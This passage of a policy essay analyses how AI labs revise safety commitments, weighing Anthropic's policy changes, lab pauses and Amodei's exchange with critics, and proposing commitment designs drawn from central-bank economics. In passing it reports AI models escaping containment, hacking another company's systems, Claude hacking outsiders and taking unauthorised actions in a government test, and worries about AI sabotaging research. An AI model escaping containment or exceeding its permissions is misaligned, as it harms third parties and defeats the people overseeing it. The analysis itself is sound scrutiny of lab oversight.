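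Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the study, so Stelling and colleagues could compare versions. DeepMind first wrote that it "will" update its safety cases (the documents in which it argues that a model is safe enough), then changed "will" to "may". It also replaced the names of three councils responsible for oversight with "appropriate governance function". xAI had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some circumstances, but later wrote only that it might do so.

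Stelling and colleagues lowered both companies' scores on the affected criteria but did not conclude that either had become less careful. They accept that a company may have learned that a commitment was badly designed, but object that without a change log and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell such a correction from a weakening of standards. They praise Anthropic for explaining version 3.0 at length. Zhu's later count shows that the explanation is not sufficient, because a reader can judge Anthropic's argument about pausing without discovering that the list of dangerous capabilities was removed.

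The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers company conduct as well as written policies. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. They relied on public evidence up to 3 June and on a survey that five of the companies answered. Each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. On a scale where 4 is an A and 2 is a C, Anthropic came first with 2.66, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01.

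The Future of Life Institute reports that these three companies and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel still gave Anthropic the best grade for its framework, a B-minus, and its overall grade was C-plus, unchanged from the previous winter. The reviewers evidently thought Anthropic's weakened policy was still better than its competitors' policies.

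The institute campaigns as well as assessing companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes its chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff", and notes that several of the reviewers share serious concerns about advanced AI. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing about policy. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies whose customers can download a model and add their own controls.

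These views could influence the grades more than the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by reading the policies. The institute is probably too hard on Google DeepMind about pauses, since the company's 2024 framework never clearly promised one. The Future of Life Institute also used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its section on frameworks, so its assessment is not fully independent of the one by Stelling and colleagues, and their agreement adds only a little evidence.

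### Rules changed just before Claude Opus 4

A company can announce a change properly and still arouse suspicion because of its timing. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model released under its ASL-3 safeguards. In the eight weeks before the release, it had twice loosened a rule that affected the launch.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the next level, ASL-4, and the tests that would warn of it before training an ASL-3 model. It dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, in version 2.1. The journalist Garrison Lovely criticised the company for this on the day of the launch, in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025). Anthropic replied, correctly, that it had by then set capability thresholds for ASL-4. However, it had not published the warning tests.

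Lovely later corrected his article to add that Anthropic had discussed the change in a document linked from its website. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels, so keeping the promise would add "unnecessary complexity". But the summary on its version-history page covered only the new commitment to re-evaluate its thresholds and left out the dropped promise, so an attentive journalist could miss a change that the company had explained.

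The second change came on 14 May, eight days before the launch. The ASL-3 security standard covers theft of model weights by Anthropic's employees as well as by outsiders. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only employees who were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, Anthropic also excluded every "sophisticated" insider, which it defined as anyone who had lasting access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access.

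Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that this exemption could cover a large share of the technical staff. Hackers often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so he doubted that Anthropic could keep out organised criminals if its standard didn't cover those employees. He also thought the change made it harder for staff to hold the company to its word. Engineers can judge a promise to stop people like them from stealing the weights, because they know how they would try.

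Anthropic's plans give his first objection some support. In October 2024 the company described, without committing to it, a system in which staff would lose permanent high-level access to the weights and get temporary access when they needed it. Under the new definition, anyone able to request that temporary access would count as a sophisticated insider.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and these people were more likely to get one by bypassing its safeguards than through theft. Only a few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. At the matching threshold for AI research, the company worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging its work from inside, which does not require theft either.

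Greenblatt answered that thieves might steal a valuable model for other reasons, and that it could then spread widely. He found the reasoning about AI research even weaker, because a less careful company or a hostile state could use stolen weights to speed up its own work. Anthropic's argument is reasonable for biological weapons, where one theft matters less than a method any user can copy. It is less convincing for AI research, because even a single thief with enough computing power could do a lot with the model.

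Anthropic called this a "minor revision", but it published a redline and explained the change, so the change was not silent in Zhu's sense. Greenblatt had accused the company of acting quietly, but he also praised it for tracking and explaining its revisions. He thought most other companies' policies were worse.

Greenblatt's more serious worry was that Anthropic might have been breaking its own policy until it revised it on 14 May. The old policy required ASL-3 security, or an equivalent temporary measure, once Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model needed it, and the company's defences may have met only the new standard. Greenblatt did not claim that Anthropic had broken the policy. It might have used stricter temporary measures until the revision, or a late review might have uncovered a problem that Anthropic then contained.

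One person who replied to Greenblatt pointed out that an unbiased company could also weaken a safety policy just as it comes into force. When nobody understands a risk well in advance, the company learns most about it as the launch approaches, and may honestly find that a rule is stricter than necessary. Greenblatt agreed that this could sometimes be right, but thought a company should avoid substantially weakening a policy so late, because outsiders then have no time to object.

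Anthropic says it had expected for some time that it might need these safeguards. It had considered the possibility when it launched its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and it released Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution. This counts against the idea that Anthropic was trying to do as little as possible. But it also had months to work out which employees the standard should cover. Its reasons for thinking the protection unnecessary would have been just as valid in March, and it has not explained why it reached that conclusion eight days before the launch.

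## Does the lab also act when it is expensive?

Anthropic's defenders often answer complaints about its written policies by pointing to money it has given up. On 21 October 2026, Dario Amodei himself replied to a critic with a list of nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at the company's expense. Some expensive acts are good evidence about a lab's aims, but others are what any sensible business would have done.

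### When a cost is evidence

A costly signal is an act that observers can learn from because an actor with other aims would lose too much by doing it. The economist Michael Spence's classic 1973 example is education. Employers can't see who is able. If able people find a degree easier to earn than others do, it helps employers identify them, even if it taught them nothing useful. It wouldn't help if everyone found the degree easy.

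For an AI lab, let *c* be what a cautious act costs the business, and *g* what the business expects to gain from it through loyal customers, eager recruits or friendlier regulators. The net price is then *c* − *g*. Let *M* be the most that a mission-driven lab would pay for the extra safety, and *P* the most that a profit-driven lab would pay. The act separates the two only if

*P* < *c* − *g* < *M*

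Suppose a lab could delay a model by a month to finish a safeguard, and would lose $150 million in sales. A mission-driven lab would pay up to $200 million for the added safety, and a profit-driven lab would pay nothing. If the delay is also expected to bring in $30 million of goodwill, it costs a net $120 million, and only the mission-driven lab will delay. If the goodwill is worth $160 million, the delay earns $10 million, so both labs will delay and outsiders can't tell which kind of lab they are watching. If the goodwill is worth $30 million but the lost sales come to $400 million, the delay costs a net $370 million and neither lab will delay.

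The test is how much the lab expected to gain when it decided. An act that looked ruinous then is still good evidence if it turned out to be lucrative, but outsiders usually see only the outcome.

Most real labs probably fall between these two types, and a lab that has partly drifted will still give up something for safety. What a lab gives up when it acts cautiously therefore sets a minimum on how much it values safety, and what it refuses to give up sets a maximum. We can infer less from a refusal if the lab doubted that the act would help. Karnofsky had doubts about pausing alone, so Anthropic could have dropped its pause commitment and still valued safety highly.

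### Calvin's nine complaints

The critic was Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. Anthropic had shared a draft federal AI bill with Congress. The draft leaked in October, and many people in AI policy objected to it. On 19 October Calvin wrote that Anthropic's response was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). He listed nine things Anthropic had done and asked what kind of company it was. Mowshowitz reproduces the list and summarises Amodei's answers.

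| Calvin's complaint about Anthropic | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| It set up a team to design its own chips | Ordinary business, and earlier than the calls to slow down |
| It made deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of its AI development tasks | The same |
| It spends heavily on computing to speed up its own AI research | The same |
| It gave up its unilateral commitments to slow or stop, in version 3.0 of its policy | It needed the flexibility |
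| It wrote a weaker compliance framework that sets no binding rules for models it uses internally | The same |
| It told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders came from a misconfiguration, and later walked this back | Anthropic could have handled it better |
| It commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House accord on superintelligence | The same |
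| It drafted a bill that would override parts of state law and make it very hard for the government to block an AI system | The same |

Amodei is right that the first four reveal little about motive. A profit-driven lab would buy as much computing power as it could, and so would a mission-driven lab that believed it had to be at the frontier. But two of the four are in tension with his own warnings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI as his first reason for slowing down, and wrote that companies must pursue this "very carefully, if at all". He can fairly say that the spending came before the warning. That defence will weaken with time, unless Anthropic publishes how much computing power it has devoted to speeding up AI research since the warning.

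The three items he conceded may be more revealing. A lapse is stronger evidence of drift when caution would have been easy. Describing an incident accurately to Congress causes a company little more than embarrassment, so haste is one of the few reasons a mission-driven lab would get it wrong. Haste is a plausible explanation here, since Anthropic later walked back the letter.

The draft bill is harder to explain as haste, because limiting the government's power to block models benefits a company that sells them. Mowshowitz considered the draft stronger than a competing bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" and leave states free to go further in most areas. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly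 agreed. The new position is less convenient for Anthropic, but Amodei set it out only after the leak had embarrassed the company.

Calvin also argued that if OpenAI had done the same nine things, Anthropic's employees would have treated them as proof of greed, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). Readers who admire Anthropic can test their own judgment by imagining OpenAI doing those nine things, and readers who dislike Anthropic can do so by imagining OpenAI delaying a finished model for four months.

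### What Amodei's main examples cost

Amodei's most striking example was the delayed model. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners could use them, for cyber defence. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October the company was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's lead over this competitor in that field therefore lasted about eight months, and for half of that time it wasn't selling the model widely.

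A purely commercial firm would have hesitated too. If criminals had used the model to break into hospitals or banks, the company could have faced lawsuits and a ban. It also faced political risk. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House shut down Anthropic's flagship models in June, after the company had released Mythos. The limited release also gave Anthropic a reason to work closely with valuable partners. A lab that withholds a model from the public can still use it for its own research, so it gives up sales without necessarily slowing that research.

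The four-month delay is good evidence only if a commercial firm would have released the model sooner. One probably would have, but nobody has published what the safeguards added between February and June, or whether Anthropic could have released the model safely in April. Those facts would show how much of the delay was optional.

Anthropic's biological safeguards are a less dramatic example but arguably a better one. Amodei says they are strict enough that biologists joke about them and rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. He says the company adopted them because of worrying results in its own trials, and that it has blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. If competitors are winning customers by blocking less, they have evidently concluded that a looser filter is better for business, even though any large AI company would want some protection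 against being blamed for an epidemic. The strict filter also costs Anthropic business every day, mostly without publicity, so each blocked request earns it less goodwill than a delay that makes headlines.

The available evidence doesn't show how much Anthropic loses by using its filters. Anthropic could publish how often they block legitimate biologists and how many contracts it has lost as a result. If it has lost only a few small laboratories as customers, even a profit-driven AI company might accept that loss to reduce a tiny risk of catastrophe.

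Of the three examples, the dispute with the Pentagon fits the condition best. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, a label that can cost a company far more than the contract in dispute. A purely commercial firm would normally concede a lot to keep such a powerful customer. Some recruits and customers probably admired the refusal, but counting on them to make up for a fight with the government would have been reckless. If Anthropic did not expect such strong retaliation, though, the loss it accepted when it refused was smaller than the one it eventually suffered.

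The refusal is also evidence about only one kind of restraint. A company may refuse to let a customer use its model in certain ways and still be unwilling to stop building a model it thinks is dangerous. Stan's six-month timeline includes both the Pentagon dispute and the weakening of Anthropic's safety pledge.

Amodei's other examples vary a good deal:

- **State regulation.** Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, California's AI safety bill, when regulation was politically unpopular. But the law binds its competitors too, which makes supporting it cheaper than adopting the same rules alone.
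- **Chip exports to China.** Amodei has compared selling AI chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", even though the seller, Nvidia, is a major investor in Anthropic, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) points out. Export controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. OpenAI would benefit in the same way, yet Mowshowitz reports that it is ceasing to support them, so self-interest may not be the whole explanation.
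- **Chinese customers.** Anthropic does not sell to companies under Chinese control, which plainly gives up revenue.
- **Publications.** The list includes long safety reports and Amodei's own essay on AI policy. Reports can reveal something awkward, but an essay is cheap.
- **A gift of stock.** Anthropic recently contributed 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. This was certainly expensive, but it is evidence of generosity more than caution, and a company about to list its shares could use the goodwill.

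Mowshowitz doesn't think any of these was a scheme, but he suspects that in several cases other considerations, which the public could not see, forced Anthropic to act. A forced act is not evidence that a lab is committed to its mission, because a profit-driven lab would have done the same.

### The calls of 12 September

Over the summer, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development. On Saturday 12 September, their leaders began using the phrase. According to Berkowitz's timeline, Dario Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. New York time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI lab SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed at 12.30, and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called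 the direction correct but said the details needed work.

In his essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

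For the second step, Amodei argued that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a good reason to coordinate, but it also makes labs' support for coordination a weak signal, because by his account they would give up little. The leader of a race may even gain if everyone agrees to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning and preparing to go public, though he is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine.

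David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down without waiting for the government. On the Monday, after Amodei had asked for an antitrust exemption so that the labs could discuss slowing down together, Sacks criticized the request in an interview reported in 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). He said that safety was a company's basic obligation, that the labs should not demand an exemption in exchange for it, and that it felt as if they were bargaining.

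Although Sacks opposes an industry-wide slowdown, his test of whether a lab will slow down alone is reasonable. Slowing down alone requires a sacrifice that a lab lobbying for a favour would rather avoid. But the test can be too harsh on a sincere lab that expects a long solitary pause to do no good. Shorter delays are a fairer test, because a lab can make them without losing its influence.

### OpenAI's pause in August

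OpenAI had already slowed its training before anyone challenged it to. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, confirms the report but describes a partial pause. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, while smaller ones continued.

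OpenAI's two reasons were that several of its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test, and that its forthcoming model Astra appeared close to the "Critical" threshold for hacking in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figure.

A profit-driven lab would probably have paused too, at least briefly, because its models had just attacked another company and a second attack could have been ruinous. The measures OpenAI kept after the two weeks are more informative. It now requires monitoring whenever its stronger models train or take tests with tools, and estimates that this uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A company that only wanted to get past the bad publicity would be tempted to cut that expense once people stopped asking about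 it.

Anthropic made a similar announcement about two weeks later. It had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observed that both companies were preparing to go public and seemed to be competing to look more attuned to safety. Amodei hopes for this kind of competition, but it also means a lab's reputation gains more from each pause, which makes the pauses weaker evidence of motive.

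### What the four companies did next

Both of those pauses came before Sacks's dare, so neither can count as an answer to it. Since then, Anthropic has done more that an outsider can check than any other lab has. Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. That month he also announced a six-week delay to the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, moving it from November to January. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei said no particular security incident had prompted the delay.

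A lab gives up more by delaying training than by withholding a finished model, because it can still use the finished model internally. But one purpose of the delay is to protect the model's weights from theft, and a purely commercial company would also want to protect its most valuable property.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause. For a company worth about $1 trillion, even a 1 per cent rise adds $10 billion, which would pay for a good deal of delay. Investors may have thought better security was worth a six-week delay, or they may have been reacting to something else in the announcement. The jump weakens the signal sent by the pause only if Amodei expected the shares to rise. He knew that the safety community had been criticising Anthropic more and more, so he had some reason to expect the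 pause to earn goodwill.

A second promise helps show how much delay Anthropic will accept when it acts alone. It will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones. In the legislation Amodei proposes, every lab would wait 60 to 90 days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Anthropic has therefore adopted less than a quarter of the wait it thinks the industry needs. One would expect this from a sincere lab worried about its rivals, but also from a lab that wants credit for caution while giving up little.

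OpenAI has mostly published plans. Altman said in an interview released on 12 September that the company would not go public this year because it had too much safety work to do. The delay may have been expensive, though companies often postpone a listing for ordinary financial reasons. Three days later, he said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), he also accepted that the shift to safety would have a cost, but thought it was worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. Public confidence helps a company's reputation, so a profit-driven company might accept the cost for the same reason.

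On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It offered initial guidelines and said it was still working on a framework. At the end of November, it proposed shared thresholds that no lab would cross without proving its safeguards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves the exact threshold open. These proposals could lead to expensive restraint later, but they have cost OpenAI little so far.

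Musk and Hassabis are harder to assess because neither named anything his company would do when he endorsed Amodei's essay, so outsiders have no specific promise to compare with what SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind do next. Google DeepMind's leaders joined a further call for limits around the start of December, but that was also a call for rules rather than a specific promise.

Anthropic has met the standard Sacks set in September, though only modestly. In December he still called Amodei's new proposals regulatory capture. He may think that asking for legislation cancels out the voluntary steps, and he did tell the labs to ask for nothing in return. But his dare was a poor test if no voluntary delay could change his mind.

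### Why nine against nine settles nothing

Amodei believes that the acts on his list "far outweigh" those on Calvin's. There is no agreed way to weigh a delayed model against a misleading letter to Congress. Even if there were, the lists would be poor evidence, because each man chose his own examples.

Suppose two labs each face 40 decisions in a year in which caution would cost money. The profit-driven lab is cautious in 10 of them, only when it expects goodwill to cover the cost. The mission-driven lab is cautious in 30. Either lab's chief executive could publish nine true examples of restraint, and a critic could find nine true lapses at either lab. These lists would look the same for both labs, although one is cautious three times as often as the other. A reader would need to see all 40 decisions from each lab to tell the two apart, including those that neither the executive nor the critic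 mentioned.

People can also reinterpret each act afterwards. Amodei acknowledged that people could suggest ulterior motives for every decision on his list. Amodei's supporters can find a safety reason for most of what Calvin lists, including the chips.

A list written in advance would leave less room for both. Before the year begins, the lab and its critics would agree on situations in which caution is likely to be expensive, and what a mission-driven lab should do in each:

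- A rival releases a comparable model while the lab is still finishing a safeguard. The lab keeps its own model back until the safeguard works.
- A major customer threatens to leave unless the lab exempts it from the biological filters. The lab refuses.
- Legislators propose a safety rule that would burden the lab more than its competitors. The lab supports it in public.

For each situation on the list, the lab would estimate the cost, and someone with no stake in the company would predict what a purely commercial firm would do. If that person expects the commercial firm to act the same way as the lab, the situation can't help tell the two apart and should come off the list. At the end of the year, the lab would report every time one of these situations arose, regardless of what it did.

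A lab might behave well only in the situations it knew people were watching, so critics could write some of the entries and leave them sealed with an outsider until the end of the year. The lab could also use the outsider to record sacrifices it had not announced, such as a contract it turned down over safety. These would be better evidence than anything in a public post, because the lab would earn no goodwill from them at the time.

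Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan after the summer's pauses that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down. Anthropic's 14-day wait is at least predictable, because it applies to each new frontier model. Eventually, one of these waits will probably come just after a competitor has taken the lead, when two weeks will matter far more to the company than they did in November.

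## Commitments that leave room to learn

A lab has to keep promises such as Anthropic's 14-day wait even when it would benefit from breaking them, but it also needs a way out of a promise it learns was a mistake. Economists have long studied the same problem in governments that promise low inflation.

A government wants workers and employers to expect low inflation when they agree on wages. Once they have signed contracts, the government can create jobs for a while by letting prices rise faster than it promised. Workers and employers expect this, so they build the extra inflation into their contracts, and the country ends up with higher prices and no extra jobs. The government would do better if it could bind itself to its promise. But a central bank that stuck to 2 per cent inflation through a bank run or a war could do a lot of damage.

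In 1992 the political scientist Susanne Lohmann published a model of a commitment that can bend in a crisis, which she summarises in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (2003). The government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but keeps the power to overrule or dismiss the banker if it accepts some political damage. In ordinary times, that damage would outweigh the benefit of overruling the banker. In a severe crisis the benefit would outweigh the damage, and the banker, knowing this, gives way just far enough that the government never has to step in.

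A lab's safety officer could end up in the central banker's position. Suppose she knows that the chief executive would accept a delay costing $50 million but would overrule one costing $5 billion. When a delay would be that expensive, she may give approval herself to avoid a fight she would lose. Outsiders would then see that the lab had never overruled its safety officer, and might wrongly conclude that its rules were strict.

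### How much breaking a promise should cost

Lohmann argues that the penalty for breaking a promise comes from its audience. A man who asks a woman over dinner how she would feel about marrying him can later say that she misunderstood, but he can't say that after making his vows in a church full of relatives. Likewise, a lab that breaks a public pledge faces penalties from the staff, customers and officials who heard it.

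Call this override cost *K*. Let *G* be the most a lab could gain by breaking a rule that is still right, and *H* what it would lose by obeying a rule that has become wrong, including any harm to other people that it cares about. The lab will break a rule whenever it stands to gain more than *K*. It will therefore resist temptation, but still abandon a bad rule, only if

*G* < *K* < *H*

Suppose a lab has promised outsiders four weeks to test every new model, and breaking that promise would cost it $200 million in lost trust. Skipping the tests would usually bring in up to $100 million of extra sales, so the lab will keep its word before an ordinary launch. Then criminals start exploiting a flaw in the model its customers are using. The lab has a corrected version ready, which will attract no new customers, but waiting four weeks would do $300 million of damage, so the lab will release it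 without the tests.

A few years later the lab is much larger. A four-week head start on a rival is now worth $2 billion, and a late correction would do $900 million of damage. No single override cost works any more, because the lab would gain more from the head start than it would lose from a late correction. If the cost is below $900 million, the lab will skip the tests whenever a rival is close. If it is above $2 billion, the lab will leave its customers exposed in an emergency. If it is in between, the lab will do both.

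Whether a cost works also depends on the lab's values. If the smaller lab had ignored most of the harm to its customers, counting only $50 million of it, no cost would have worked for it either. A good escape clause is therefore hardest to write for a company that has already drifted.

One answer to severe temptation is to allow no exceptions. Using a model of monetary policy, the economists Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe found that a central bank should have less discretion as the temptation to inflate grows, and none once the temptation is strong enough. For an AI lab, that would mean a fixed limit, probably a legal one. People would have to accept that the lab will sometimes obey the limit when it shouldn't.

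Another answer is for the lab to promise to give away any profit it makes by using an exception. The large lab would then gain little by skipping the tests to beat a rival, but could still prevent $900 million of damage in an emergency. Accountants would struggle to calculate the profit from a four-week head start, and the lab would keep other benefits, such as a stronger position with investors. But even with a rough estimate, the more the lab profited from an exception, the more it would have to give away.

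The penalty for missing a commitment can also depend on the reason. From 1973 Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced a target for the money supply every year. It regularly missed the target and explained why to the specialists who followed its work, and according to Lohmann its reputation did not suffer. Few ordinary voters would have followed the explanation, so they could not have excused the misses in this way. Voters can punish a government severely, but only crudely. The experts who can tell a good excuse from a bad one usually have little power to punish anyone.

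AI labs have a similar problem with their audiences. Ryan Greenblatt could explain what was wrong with Anthropic's change to its rule on insiders, but he had no power to stop it. Most investors and customers have more power but will never read the footnote. A lab that wants to learn without losing all credibility should give some of that power to people who can understand its reasons.

A high override cost can discourage strong commitments even if nobody ever incurs it. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, describe the cost of reneging as a key reason why policymakers avoid strong commitments on exchange rates. Karnofsky's regret that Anthropic promised so much in 2023 suggests that AI labs may react the same way.

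### METR's clause and the case for revising instead

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed an escape clause on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic issued its first policy. Karnofsky had worked with METR on the idea. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) warns that careful developers might slow down while careless ones rush ahead. METR suggested that in this situation a lab could keep building stronger models, but only if it believed its rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The lab would have to continue its safety tests and keep working with governments on limits for all developers, including itself.

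The lab would also have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was "no longer safe". It would have to say that AI systems, including its own, posed an immediate risk of catastrophe.

METR chose these audiences well. Engineers who hear such an admission can resign, directors can't later claim ignorance, and officials can intervene. The admission should also be easier for an honest lab to make. Raising the alarm helps a company that really fears its rivals, because it wants governments to act. If the company only wants to sell its next model, the admission brings it bad publicity and perhaps an investigation.

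Karnofsky now thinks that the clause relied on tests that would clearly show when models had become dangerous and on officials willing to act on a warning, and that neither came about. He expects a long period in which labs can prove neither safety nor danger, and a lab could not honestly announce an immediate catastrophe during that time.

He has broader reasons for preferring to revise a policy openly. A commitment that correctly anticipates the future helps keep a company from doing the wrong thing later, but a mistaken one gets in the way of good decisions. Staff who think a rule is unreasonable may follow its wording and ignore its purpose. He also worries that treating every loosened promise as dishonourable will make people afraid to admit mistakes.

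Karnofsky fears that a lone pause would look like a false alarm, but Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic would have credibly shown that it considered the risks serious, and could have pushed others to act. That is a good argument for pausing, but a weaker one for METR's clause, because a lab invokes the clause to carry on.

A better defence of the clause is that Karnofsky's objection applies mainly to its wording. A lab that can't prove there is danger can still truthfully say, "We cannot show that this is safe, and we are going ahead for the following reasons." Karnofsky says he would tone down the language about immediate risk if he were writing the clause today.

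An exception also ends, and the lab has to justify the next one, whereas a revision changes the rule for good. An exception is therefore more suitable when the rule is sound but the circumstances are unusual. If the rule was badly designed from the start, repeated exceptions would only teach people to ignore them. Karnofsky and his critics disagree about which kind of rule Anthropic's pause commitment was. An escape clause can't resolve that disagreement, but it can prevent the company from deciding the matter alone.

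### Terms a lab can set in advance

A lab can make bad exceptions harder without blocking good ones. It has several ways to do this, and each has a weakness.

| Term | How it resists temptation | How it leaves room to learn | How a lab could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers and evidence named in advance | The lab can't choose its reason after seeing the launch schedule | Everyone knows which findings would justify a change | Write triggers so vague that something always fits |
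| A waiting period | The lab can't loosen a rule just in time for a launch | Critics can find errors before the change takes effect | Call every case an emergency |
| Approval by people with no financial stake | The approvers gain nothing from a launch | They can accept a good reason | Pick sympathetic approvers, or tell them little |
| An expiry date | The lab has to defend an old exception again | A bad pledge can end without a scandal | Let a good pledge lapse and say nothing |
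| Graded public goals | A missed goal is embarrassing | The lab can miss one for a good reason and explain | Set easy goals and mark its own work |

No list of triggers can be complete. Lohmann writes that the one thing planners can foresee is that something unforeseen will happen. A lab therefore needs a way to act on a reason it did not list, but doing so should be harder than acting on a listed one. It might require a longer wait, or the agreement of every approver instead of most of them.

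Waiting periods would have mattered most in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. A 90-day notice requirement would have made it publish the proposal by 13 February. Greenblatt could then have objected while Anthropic still had time to change the text or improve its defences. The wait should apply only when a lab loosens a rule. A lab that discovers a safeguard is too weak should be able to strengthen it the same day.

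Expiry dates are safer on exceptions than on pledges, because a lab can escape an expiring pledge by doing nothing, while an exception that lapses after, say, 90 days restores the rule unless the lab acts. An end date on a pledge can still be useful. A company may be willing to promise something demanding for two years that it would never promise indefinitely, and nobody who relied on the pledge could claim they expected it to last longer.

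Graded goals come closest to what the Bundesbank did. But the Bundesbank's targets were tracked by specialists who had the expertise and a strong interest in doing so, while Anthropic grades its own safety Roadmap. Goals are also a poor substitute for limits. Getting halfway to a goal for better security is still progress, but half the necessary protection may be useless when a lab trains a dangerous model.

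Lohmann adds that engineers sometimes design one part of a machine to break first under stress, because it is cheap to replace and its failure protects everything else. Safety policies could work the same way if each pledge had its own conditions for ending. Anthropic might then have dropped its most demanding security standard in 2026 while keeping, for example, its promise to write an affirmative case. Instead it rewrote the whole policy, and outsiders had to judge 86 material changes at once.

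### Who could refuse a change

Approval by disinterested people is worth little if they can't refuse. At Anthropic, the obvious people to ask are the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes them as financially disinterested, with the power to elect and remove a majority of the board. Their single special share carries no vote on other shareholder matters.

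The seven co-founders control those other matters through a company they own, which holds another special share with 50.1 per cent of the vote, however many shares the public buys. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders can't agree, their share follows the public's vote. The share disappears once that company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

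The trustees have less direct influence over safety policy than their power over the board suggests. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, so they act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. Anthropic must consult them before changing the Responsible Scaling Policy but does not need their consent. Since April 2026 it has also had to brief them regularly.

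The trustees therefore could not have vetoed version 3.0. They could have put pressure on the directors they had chosen, or replaced them, but replacing directors is a drastic response to one policy change, and far out of proportion to a footnote. The Bundesbank was better protected because changing the law that guaranteed its independence required the consent of the upper house of parliament, which Germany's regional governments controlled. Those governments strongly valued their right to appoint members of the bank's council, so the central government could change the bank only slowly and with some political damage to itself.

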